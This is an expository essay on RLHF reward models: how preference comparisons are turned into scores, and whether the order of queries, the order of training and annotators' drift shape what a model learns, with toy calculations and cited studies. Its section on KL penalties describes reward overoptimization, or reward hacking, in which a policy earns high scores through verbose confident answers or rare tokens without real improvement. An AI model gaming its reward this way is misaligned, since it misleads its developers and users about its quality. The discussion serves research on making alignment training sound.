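# How the order of preference queries shapes what a reward model learns

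## How comparisons train a reward model, and where order can enter

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply or a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement. Developers build one when they want an AI system to do something that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. They show people two examples at a time, ask which is better, and adjust the network until its scores predict the answers. Then they train a second system, the policy, to produce behaviour that scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that it is now one stage of a longer process, in which other stages teach a language model to imitate worked examples or reward it for answers that a program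 can check.

People answer thousands of these questions one after another, and the training program processes the answers in its own order. The standard theory of the method does not include either order. Both may still affect the scores, depending on the details of the training.

### Comparisons and scores

A comparison is a question about which of two responses or behaviours is better, together with its answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors could pick either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and 700 answers were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The researchers asked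 for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

With language models, the two items are usually replies to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected comparisons faster by having labellers rank four to nine replies at once. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons.

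To get from answers to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

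Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. With this reward gap of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The figure rises to 95% with a gap of 3 and is 50% with no gap, so a comparison with a small gap is a hard one to predict.

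The formula simplifies how real annotators behave. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. People also make some mistakes however large the difference in reward, whereas the formula predicts that mistakes all but vanish as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random.

Training means choosing scores under which the recorded answers are as probable as possible. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise is

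$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

In the example above, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A, as the model predicted, and 1.31 if the person chose B. The loss on a dataset is the average over its comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses the same loss on current preference data.

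The average in the loss is derived from the probability of the whole dataset. If the answers are independent of each other given the true reward, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, write out the product for a wider family of feedback and state the independence assumption explicitly. Products and sums are the same in any order, so the loss does not depend on which comparison came first.

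### One batch at a time

Developers train large networks by stochastic gradient descent because nobody can solve directly for the best parameters. The program takes a small batch of comparisons, computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. One full pass through the data is called an epoch. Developers normally shuffle the data beforehand so that related examples are not grouped together.

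Order can matter because the effect of a comparison depends on what the model has already learned. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has magnitude $1 - \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 95%, the magnitude is 0.05. If it gives the correct answer only 27%, the magnitude is 0.73. The same comparison can therefore change the parameters a lot or hardly at all, depending on when the model sees it.

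A toy reward model with a single parameter $w$ shows the effect. It scores a reply as $w$ times its length and trains on two comparisons, each between replies that differ by one unit of length. The longer reply wins one comparison and the shorter reply wins the other. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a step size of 1. If the longer reply's win comes first, $w$ rises to 0.5, and the other comparison then lowers it by 0.62, to −0.12. In the opposite order, $w$ ends at +0.12. After one epoch, the last comparison alone determines whether the model favours short or long replies. If training keeps cycling through the two comparisons with gradually shrinking steps, $w$ settles at zero in either order, because the total loss is lowest there.

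Real training uses far smaller steps and far more data than this, which weakens the effect, but it also often stops early. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train a reward model for a single epoch, because further passes tend to make the network overfit, or memorise chance details of its training set.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that the reward model overfitted within a single epoch when the developers shuffled all the comparisons together. Comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, and with nine replies in a ranking, each reply could take part in eight separate updates. Putting all comparisons from one prompt into the same batch element stopped the overfitting and gave much better accuracy on held-out data. The arrangement of a fixed dataset therefore had a real effect, but this is weak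 evidence about order itself, because the change also reduced the number of separate updates that each reply went through.

### From scores to behaviour

A round of RLHF on a language model usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. That model generates pairs of replies to a set of prompts, people compare the replies in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm (in most of the work here, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable.

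Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy actually maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. In general form,

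$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when two models behave identically and grows as their outputs differ more. If the starting model picked each of two replies 50% of the time and the trained policy now picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. Its training data cover a limited range of replies, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that comparisons leave the reward underdetermined outside that range. As the policy improves, it writes replies unlike any in the data, and some of them score highly without being better. Lambert's examples include long-winded, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that trigger a high score. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is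 called reward overoptimization or reward hacking. It differs from overfitting because the policy really has become better at earning the score, but the score was the wrong target.

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose scores count as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then scored the policy with both. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or declined. A KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence.

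How far a policy can safely diverge depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. Doubling the data therefore only slightly increases how far the policy can safely diverge. The formula takes into account only the number of comparisons. The theory behind it also assumes that nobody used information about the rewards to choose the pairs, which excludes any procedure that uses earlier answers to choose the next question.

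### Repeating the loop

One remedy for stale data is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons on the latest policy's replies, train a reward model that takes them into account, and train the policy again. InstructGPT's developers described this option, although most of their comparisons came from the early supervised models. Christiano and colleagues had already run a continuous version, in which the policy acted, people compared clips of its recent behavior, and the reward model updated, all at the same time.

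*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the loop as an algorithm. In each round, the current policy writes two replies per prompt, and a gold reward model picks the better one. The developer then trains a fresh reward model for five epochs on the newest comparisons alone, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from all rounds. Each reward model starts from the same base network. In the simplest setting, which uses only the newest reward model, an early comparison can affect a later reward model only if it is still in the training data or if it influenced an earlier policy whose replies are in that data. If developers instead kept training the old reward model, early comparisons would also persist in its parameters.

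### Doing without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip a stage. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective above, reward minus KL penalty. For any reward function the best possible policy under that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

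The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible reply, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can run backwards and give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the policy:

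$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

In DPO, the policy is also an implicit reward model. Its score for a reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's current probability and its probability when training began. This matters for questions of order because each comparison changes the policy itself, whereas in ordinary RLHF a quirk in the reward model affects behaviour only through a further stage of training. Overoptimization occurs in DPO too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the same kind of curve, rising and then falling as divergence grows, fits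 this family of methods.

### Three routes for order

Arguments about order often run together three things that can happen separately.

The simplest route is training order, where the program processes a fixed dataset in one sequence or another, as in the toy case about length. To isolate this route, an experimenter trains on the same comparisons in different orders, with the same labels, starting parameters and number of updates. The experiment also needs several random shuffles, because the spread in their results shows how much difference chance makes. A curriculum, meaning a planned order that usually runs from easy to hard, has to outperform the shuffles by more than that spread before the gain can be attributed to the planning.

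Earlier answers can also affect which questions come later. In active selection, a program deliberately chooses the next query by how much its answer should teach the model. Even without such a program, early answers shape the reward model, which shapes the policy, which produces the behaviour that people judge next. Either way, the earlier answers affect which comparisons the final dataset contains, so reshuffling it afterwards would not undo the effect. The right test compares different query rules with the same number of labels. Christiano and colleagues did this with 700 simulated answers per robotics run and 5,500 per Atari run. In one variant they chose queries at random instead of by disagreement among several reward models, and in another they asked every question at the start of training.

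The effects of training order and query choice can easily be mixed together. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), an ensemble of ten reward models takes ten gradient steps over all the pairs collected so far after each new answer. The variance in the ensemble's predictions then guides the choice of the next query. Earlier pairs are available in more of these updates, from all of them for the first pair to only one for the last.

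The third possibility is that order affects the annotator's answers. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) object that annotators' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, even though training treats each answer as independent. If so, the loss is derived from an incorrect product of probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the same concern and mentions anchoring, in which something a person saw earlier biases a later response.

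Direct evidence of order effects comes mostly from other labelling tasks. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets and found that a label could shift towards the previous one or away from it. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed the second effect: after a run of highly subjective texts, the next ones seemed more objective than they would have otherwise. Comparisons may suffer less from this than ratings do, because an annotator who becomes stricter is stricter about both responses. A change in what the annotator values, such as putting accuracy above friendliness, would not cancel out in the same way.

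An experimenter can isolate the annotator's part by asking the same question at different points in a session and checking which way the answers move. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research papers, used hidden repeats to do this. Its two annotators kept their original label on 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items, and the few changes into and out of the label "annoying" showed no significant lean in either direction, which looks more like noise than drift. However, one annotator used that label more in the second batch than in the first. The batches were on different days and the rate stayed flat within each, so repeats within a single day would have missed the change. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot detect such changes because the gold model is a fixed function that always returns the same preference for a given pair.

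There are four competing views on the combined effect of these routes in practice. One is that order stops mattering once developers pool all the comparisons and train on them together, because the loss is the same sum in any order. Another is that early comparisons have lasting effects that later data only partly correct. A third, held by advocates of curricula, is that easy comparisons should come first, so that the model learns the basics before it is trained on close calls and doubtful labels. The fourth is that developers should draw new queries from the policy as it improves, because judgements of its old behaviour are a poor guide to its new behaviour.

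## The case that order stops mattering once all comparisons are pooled

The simplest of the four views is that the order of comparisons doesn't matter if a developer keeps all of them and trains on them together. On this view, a single pass over the data can leave traces of the order, but only because training is unfinished, and more training removes them.

### One likelihood for every order

The argument starts from the likelihood, the product of probabilities from which the loss is derived. A product is the same in any order, so reordering the comparisons does not change how well a given set of scores explains them.

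The usual derivation assumes independent answers, but a weaker assumption is enough. A judge who likes one item will favour it in every comparison where it appears, so that judge's answers are correlated. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, describes models that account for this with random effects, unknown quantities that represent judges' personal leanings. The likelihood is then the product of the answer probabilities, averaged over the possible values of those leanings, and it is still the same in any order. Order affects the likelihood only if an answer depends on its place in the sequence or on what came before it.

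The view also covers questions that a program chose in the light of earlier answers. If $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $q_t$ for the question at step $t$, $y_t$ for the answer and $h_{t-1}$ for everything recorded before that step, the probability of a record of $T$ comparisons is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t \mid h_{t-1})\, P(y_t \mid q_t, \theta).$$

The rule for choosing questions determines the first factor, which does not contain $\theta$. A Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each possible $\theta$ by the likelihood. The first factor is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels, and the result is the same as if someone had fixed the questions in advance. This works only if each choice of question depended on nothing but recorded answers and chance. If an engineer tried questions out on colleagues, kept the ones that got a clear verdict and threw the colleagues'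 answers away, the choice of questions would contain information about $\theta$ that the calculation ignores.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, pool adaptive queries in this way. Their program picks each new pair using all the answers so far, then fits the reward by maximising the likelihood of all the comparisons together. But the error bound they quote for that fit assumes a fixed design, in which no answer influences which other questions are asked.

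An example shows why the assumption matters. A program asks one annotator to choose between two equally good replies, X and Y. If X wins, it stops. If Y wins, it asks a second annotator. X ends up with 100% of the votes half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time. Its share averages 62.5%, although annotators are equally likely to choose either reply. The Bayesian calculation remains valid because its guarantee is different. Averaged over the prior, events that it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, whatever rule chose the questions.

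### A worked example with two weights

Even when two orderings give the same likelihood, training is guaranteed to end in the same place only if the loss has a single lowest point. A linear reward model, which multiplies each feature of a reply by a weight and adds up the results, nearly meets this condition. Its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no separate valleys where training could settle. Adding a penalty on the squared weights, a form of regularization, gives the loss exactly one lowest point.

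For example, a reward model might have one weight for length and one for quality, both starting at 0, and train with a step size of 1. In pair A, the winning reply is 2 units longer and 1 unit better than the loser, so the feature difference is (2, 1). In pair B, the winner is 1 unit shorter and 1 unit better, so the difference is (−1, 1). Each update multiplies the feature difference by the probability the model currently gives to the loser being preferred, then adds the result to the weights.

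If A comes first, that probability is 0.5 and the weights move to (1, 0.5). Pair B's winner now scores 0.5 below its loser, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.62. The second update adds (−0.62, 0.62). The table shows the result for both orders, and the probability the model would then give to a new reply beating one that is 2 units shorter and 1 unit better.

| Training | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Chance given to the longer, worse reply |
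|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, A then B | 0.38 | 1.12 | 41% |
| One pass, B then A | 0.74 | 1.12 | 59% |
| Regularized, to convergence, either order | 0.16 | 0.65 | 42% |

After one pass, the order alone decides which of the two new replies scores higher. The last pair counts more, with a multiplier of 0.62 against 0.50 for the first, because the two pairs push the weight on length in opposite directions and the first update makes the second answer look unlikely. The last pair would count less if both pairs favoured the same features, because the model would already lean towards the second answer and learn less from it.

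For the last row of the table, the loss is the sum of the losses on the two pairs plus a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared weights. Training on this loss with gradually shrinking steps leads to the same weights from either order. Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever, because doubling any weights that get both pairs right lowers the loss. The guarantee of identical weights also depends on the model being linear. Most current reward models are deep networks, whose loss can have many low points, so for them the argument is only a reason to expect that order will not matter much.

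### Restart, shuffle and train on everything

A developer who accepts the argument stores every comparison with its prompt and both replies. After each round of collection, the developer shuffles the comparisons from all rounds together and trains a new reward model on them, starting from the pretrained checkpoint (the language model before any training on comparisons). Restarting removes whatever the old parameters had kept from the early rounds, and shuffling keeps the newest comparisons from all coming last. This takes more computing than updating the old model would. Wolf and colleagues tried this kind of pooling, among other options, in their experiments on iterated RLHF.

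Shuffling can go too far, as the overfitting of InstructGPT's reward model showed in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains it as hidden repetition: the network tended to overfit whenever it went through the data more than once, and scattering one prompt's comparisons repeats the same replies within an epoch. When the developers moved each prompt's comparisons into one batch, they also averaged the losses. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked replies, the loss is

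$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(\text{chosen},\, \text{rejected})} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, \text{chosen}) - r_\theta(x, \text{rejected})\big).$$

Keeping the comparisons together was also cheaper, since the network had to process each reply only once instead of again for every comparison.

Lambert points out that without the average, prompts with more replies contribute more to the total loss. A ranking of nine replies would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The developers had therefore changed the loss as well as the arrangement of the data, and some of the improvement may have come from the new weighting of prompts.

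Developers can easily shuffle prompts while keeping each prompt's comparisons together, so the finding is only a minor problem for pooling in practice. It is a bigger problem for the theory, because order stops mattering at the optimum of the training loss, and developers usually stop before reaching it to avoid overfitting. Stronger regularization could in principle let them train longer without overfitting. Developers who stop early have no guarantee that order won't matter, and have to rely on small steps and good shuffling to limit its effect.

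### When the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with unlimited data and perfect training, the reward can depend on which policy wrote the replies. Whenever no set of scores exactly reproduces people's preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that writes the same replies in different proportions can lead to different reward gaps.

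The proof relies on the fact that the best fit scores each reply so that its predicted average win rate against replies drawn from the policy equals its real one. Changing the proportions in which replies are drawn changes each reply's opponents, and therefore its average win rate. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one set of scores would match the averages for any proportions, so the proportions would make no difference.

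One of their examples has three annotators who each rank three replies consistently, but whose majority preferences form a cycle. Two of the three prefer the short reply to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed reply to the friendly one, and two prefer the friendly reply to the short one. Even with these preferences fixed, the fitted scores depend on how often the policy writes each reply. If it writes all three equally often, each wins half its comparisons and the best fit scores them equally. If half of the policy's replies are detailed and the rest divide evenly, short gets the highest score and friendly the lowest, because short beats the most common opponent and friendly loses to it. If half are friendly instead, detailed gets the highest score and short the lowest.

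Order can therefore still matter in iterated RLHF, because early comparisons influence later policies and so how often those policies produce each reply.

A defender of pooling can answer that this effect comes from what the pool contains. The best fit to a given pool is the same whatever the training order, and a developer who knows which policy wrote each reply can give under-represented replies more weight. That seems right, but it narrows the claim to the order of training, which doesn't change the optimum. The order of collection can still affect what the pool contains.

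Munos and colleagues propose a different remedy, a preference model that takes both replies as input and predicts which one wins. In the ideal case, it learns the true probability for every pair, regardless of who wrote the replies, so a developer can keep it from one round to the next and add data. They concede that with limited data or an imperfect network, it too would depend on the sampling. They argue that an ordinary reward model needs "complete relearning" in each iteration. Advocates of pooling also advise starting afresh, but Munos and colleagues do so because the data shifts, not because of the order of training.

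Their theorem shows that the dependence exists, but not how large it is. In their text summarisation experiment, a large language model judge preferred their best policy to a standard RLHF policy about 60% of the time. This result doesn't measure the dependence either, because the two policies differed in the kind of model as well as the training method, and the researchers warn against treating the comparison as fair.

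### When earlier questions change the answers

The product of probabilities is computed from the answers annotators gave. If they would have answered differently had the questions come in another order, shuffling the comparisons afterwards can't recover those other answers.

In one dataset that Mathur and colleagues analysed, workers read about two events and said which happened first, a task similar to comparison labelling. Among workers who mostly agreed with experts, the odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if they had just given it than if they had just given the other. This could be the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a run is due to end. Translation ratings instead shifted towards the previous score. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers only reduced this difference to 0.12, because they had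 all seen the items in the same order.

Contrast also affects judgments within a single comparison. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a system for separating sounds in a recording, reports that listeners gave an output a lower absolute score when a better one was next to it. This is a problem for ratings, but it need not change which output listeners prefer.

Labelling can also change gradually over a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed 44,550 labels that 908 people gave to tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". They suspect fatigue or boredom but could not establish the cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three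 annotators over seven batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Two annotators accounted for most of the growth in long runs, in the same late batches where agreement fell most steeply. In comparison labelling, a tired annotator might similarly keep clicking on the left-hand reply. If the program puts replies on the left or right at random, those clicks choose between the replies at random, which weakens the signal without favouring any kind of reply.

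In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. People who had a fixed favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at the same rate, so noise alone could explain the result, without any drift in their preferences.

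Noise of this sort can bias pooled data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Pooling everyone's ratings therefore makes the average more lenient. These are ratings rather than comparisons, and they don't show that an earlier question caused a later inconsistency.

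*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests one way a comparison might affect the next. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of those cases, and many defended the swapped response. Wu cites earlier work with photographs of faces in which such false choices influenced people's later choices. The experiment with AI responses did not test for this effect, and ordinary annotators do not have their choices switched. But the results suggest that people judging unfamiliar text often have no firm preference.

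The evidence is stronger that what happens before the questions affects the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. The rules set how many points everything is worth, but not how to judge a route that stops partway. A person can judge it by the points collected so far (partial return) or by how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones (regret).

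In the main training experiment, three groups of ten people judged the same 50 pairs. One group had learned to calculate partial return, another had learned to calculate regret, and a control group had learned neither. Both kinds of training moved people's choices significantly towards the method they had been taught. When the researchers trained people in one game and questioned them in another, the effect of partial return training carried over, but the effect of regret training did not. They suspect that people tired because regret is harder to calculate, and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating.

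Rewording the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" significantly shifted people towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved people slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging routes significantly moved people towards regret instead.

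Although none of these experiments varied the order of the comparisons, they show that an annotator's answers can change while the underlying reward stays the same, and that the effect of a lesson can last through dozens of questions. A developer who revises the instructions halfway through a project may therefore pool answers to two different questions.

The best defence of pooling separates the order in which questions are asked from the order in which the model trains on the answers. If an answer depends on the previous question, or on how long the annotator has been working, the developer can store that information with the comparison and include it in the model. The likelihood is then a product over comparisons and their recorded circumstances, so the program can again process them in any order. An easier option is to randomize the order of the questions. Mathur and colleagues recommend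 giving every worker a separate random order, which turns a shared bias into independent noise that averages out over several workers. Beck and colleagues also advise random order, but observe that in active learning the order is often chosen to suit the model instead.

Averaging has limits even when the errors are random. When Wu randomly reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset, the smaller of two reward models still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly, but its average reward gap shrank by more than half. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the signal in both models. If fatigue or anchoring mostly changes the labels on close comparisons, which seems likely, it will harm the reward model more than the same number of errors spread evenly.

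Randomization does not remove the effect of a change that affects all annotators at once, such as a stressful month or a new set of instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a hypothesis about when such changes still matter after pooling. If annotators' states vary independently around a stable judgement, more data dilutes the effect. But if one state prevails for a long time and pushes judgements in the same direction, the reward model learns the shifted preferences however many comparisons there are. They describe how to test this but have no measurements yet. Testing it on existing data would be hard, because preference datasets often include timestamps but usually omit workload, breaks and what the annotator had seen earlier.

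## The case that early comparisons have lasting effects

The guarantee behind pooling does not cover deep networks. People who worry about early comparisons make the stronger claim that what a network learns first changes how well it learns everything afterwards. If the longer reply wins in the first few thousand comparisons a reward model trains on, the model might keep rewarding length even after training on plenty of evidence about quality.

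There is good evidence that early training can do lasting harm, but nearly all of it comes from image classifiers, small language models and simulated robots. Reward models do learn shortcut features, which are surface properties, such as length, that predict the preferences in the training data but are not what people value. There is much less evidence about whether the order of the comparisons affects which shortcuts they learn.

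### How one feature crowds out another

A linear reward model learns only how to weight a fixed set of features, while a deep network also learns the features themselves, using several layers of weights that multiply one another. While the weights behind a feature are small, the feature adds little to the score and each update changes it only slightly. As those weights grow, the same error produces larger updates, so the gap between a feature that starts growing early and the others tends to widen.

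A small change to the earlier example with two weights shows the effect. Let the score be

$$r = u_1^2 \times \text{length} + u_2^2 \times \text{quality},$$

where the squares stand in for two layers with equal weights. Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ start at 0.1, and the step size is 1. If the winner of a pair is $d_1$ units longer and $d_2$ units better than the loser, and the model gives the loser a probability $p$ of winning, one update is

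$$u_i \leftarrow u_i\,(1 + 2\,p\,d_i).$$

The model trains on five pairs, once each. In three, the winner is one unit longer and no better, a difference of (1, 0). In the other two, the winner is one unit longer and one unit better, a difference of (1, 1).

| Order | Error $p$ on the two (1, 1) pairs | Final length weight $u_1^2$ | Final quality weight $u_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only pairs first | 0.36, 0.15 | 2.88 | 0.05 |
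| Length-only pairs last | 0.50, 0.48 | 2.90 | 0.15 |

When the length-only pairs come first, the weight on length grows enough that the model gives the right answer a 64% chance by the fourth pair and 85% by the fifth. This leaves little error to drive learning about quality, so the weight on quality barely grows. In the reverse order, the model sees the two informative pairs while its predictions are still near chance, and the weight on quality ends up three times as large. A linear model that starts from zero and trains on the same pairs ends with quality weights of 0.40 and 0.77 in the two orders, a ratio of about two. The shrinking error therefore accounts for much of the effect, and the multiplication of weights makes it larger.

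More training on the same five pairs hardly helps. After a hundred further passes, the quality weights would be roughly 0.08 and 0.23, still about a factor of three apart. A pair in which the shorter response wins does help. If the model were then trained on a pair whose winner was one unit shorter and one unit better, its error would jump to 0.94, and a single update would multiply the quality weight by about eight in either case.

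The example also shows that the effect of order can be modest. Both models rely too heavily on length, mostly because it predicts all five answers, and the order of the queries makes this worse. One unit of length counts for as much as 58 units of quality in the first model and 19 in the second.

Researchers call this crowding out gradient starvation. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how the most frequent features in a dataset slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) supplies a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ when training is complete. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

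$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens when two features overlap in the training examples and one is stronger. In one demonstration, the researchers shifted two curved groups of points very slightly, until a straight line could just separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then used the points' horizontal position and ignored the vertical, and neither longer training nor the usual forms of regularization changed that.

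The theorem supports the importance of order less than it may seem to. It covers very wide networks that behave like linear models, trained to convergence with a penalty on large weights. That loss has a single minimum, so the strong feature suppresses the weak one whatever the order of the examples. The theorem explains why models favor shortcuts, but showing that an early shortcut does more harm than a late one requires either a network that learns its own features, as in the toy example, or training that stops before it converges. Reward models usually meet both conditions.

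### Starting on balanced data

If what a network learns early lasts, a good start should keep it from relying on a shortcut. Researchers have tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images show a waterbird in front of water or a landbird in front of land. A network can classify most of them correctly using only the background.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, first worked out the theory for a simplified version of the problem. In their two-layer network, the response $x$ to a feature grows at each step as

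$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ depends on how strong the feature is and how reliably it predicts the label. Because growth depends on the square of $x$, a small difference in $A$ soon becomes a large difference in what the network has learned. The network learns the shortcut first if

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\alpha - 1),$$

where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the real feature and the shortcut, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer. With $\alpha$ at 95% and a background twice as strong as the bird, the right-hand side is more than seven times the left. In balanced data $\alpha$ is one half, the right-hand side is zero, and the updates to the shortcut cancel out.

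Their training method, progressive data expansion, follows from this. It starts with equal numbers of every combination of bird and background, which in Waterbirds means only 224 of the 4,795 images. After a warm-up on those, it adds the rest in small random portions. Deng and colleagues also tried it on CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst combination.

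| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the start | 70.0% | 45.0% | 58.2% |
| Balanced subset only | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.7% |
| Balanced subset, then gradual expansion | 90.3% | 91.0% | 71.5% |

The middle row is the most relevant to order because it shows that, on the first two datasets, most of the gain comes from the balanced subset alone, with no sequence. Comparing the first and third rows doesn't isolate the effect of order either, because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on its worst group in validation data. That version may have trained on only part of the remaining images.

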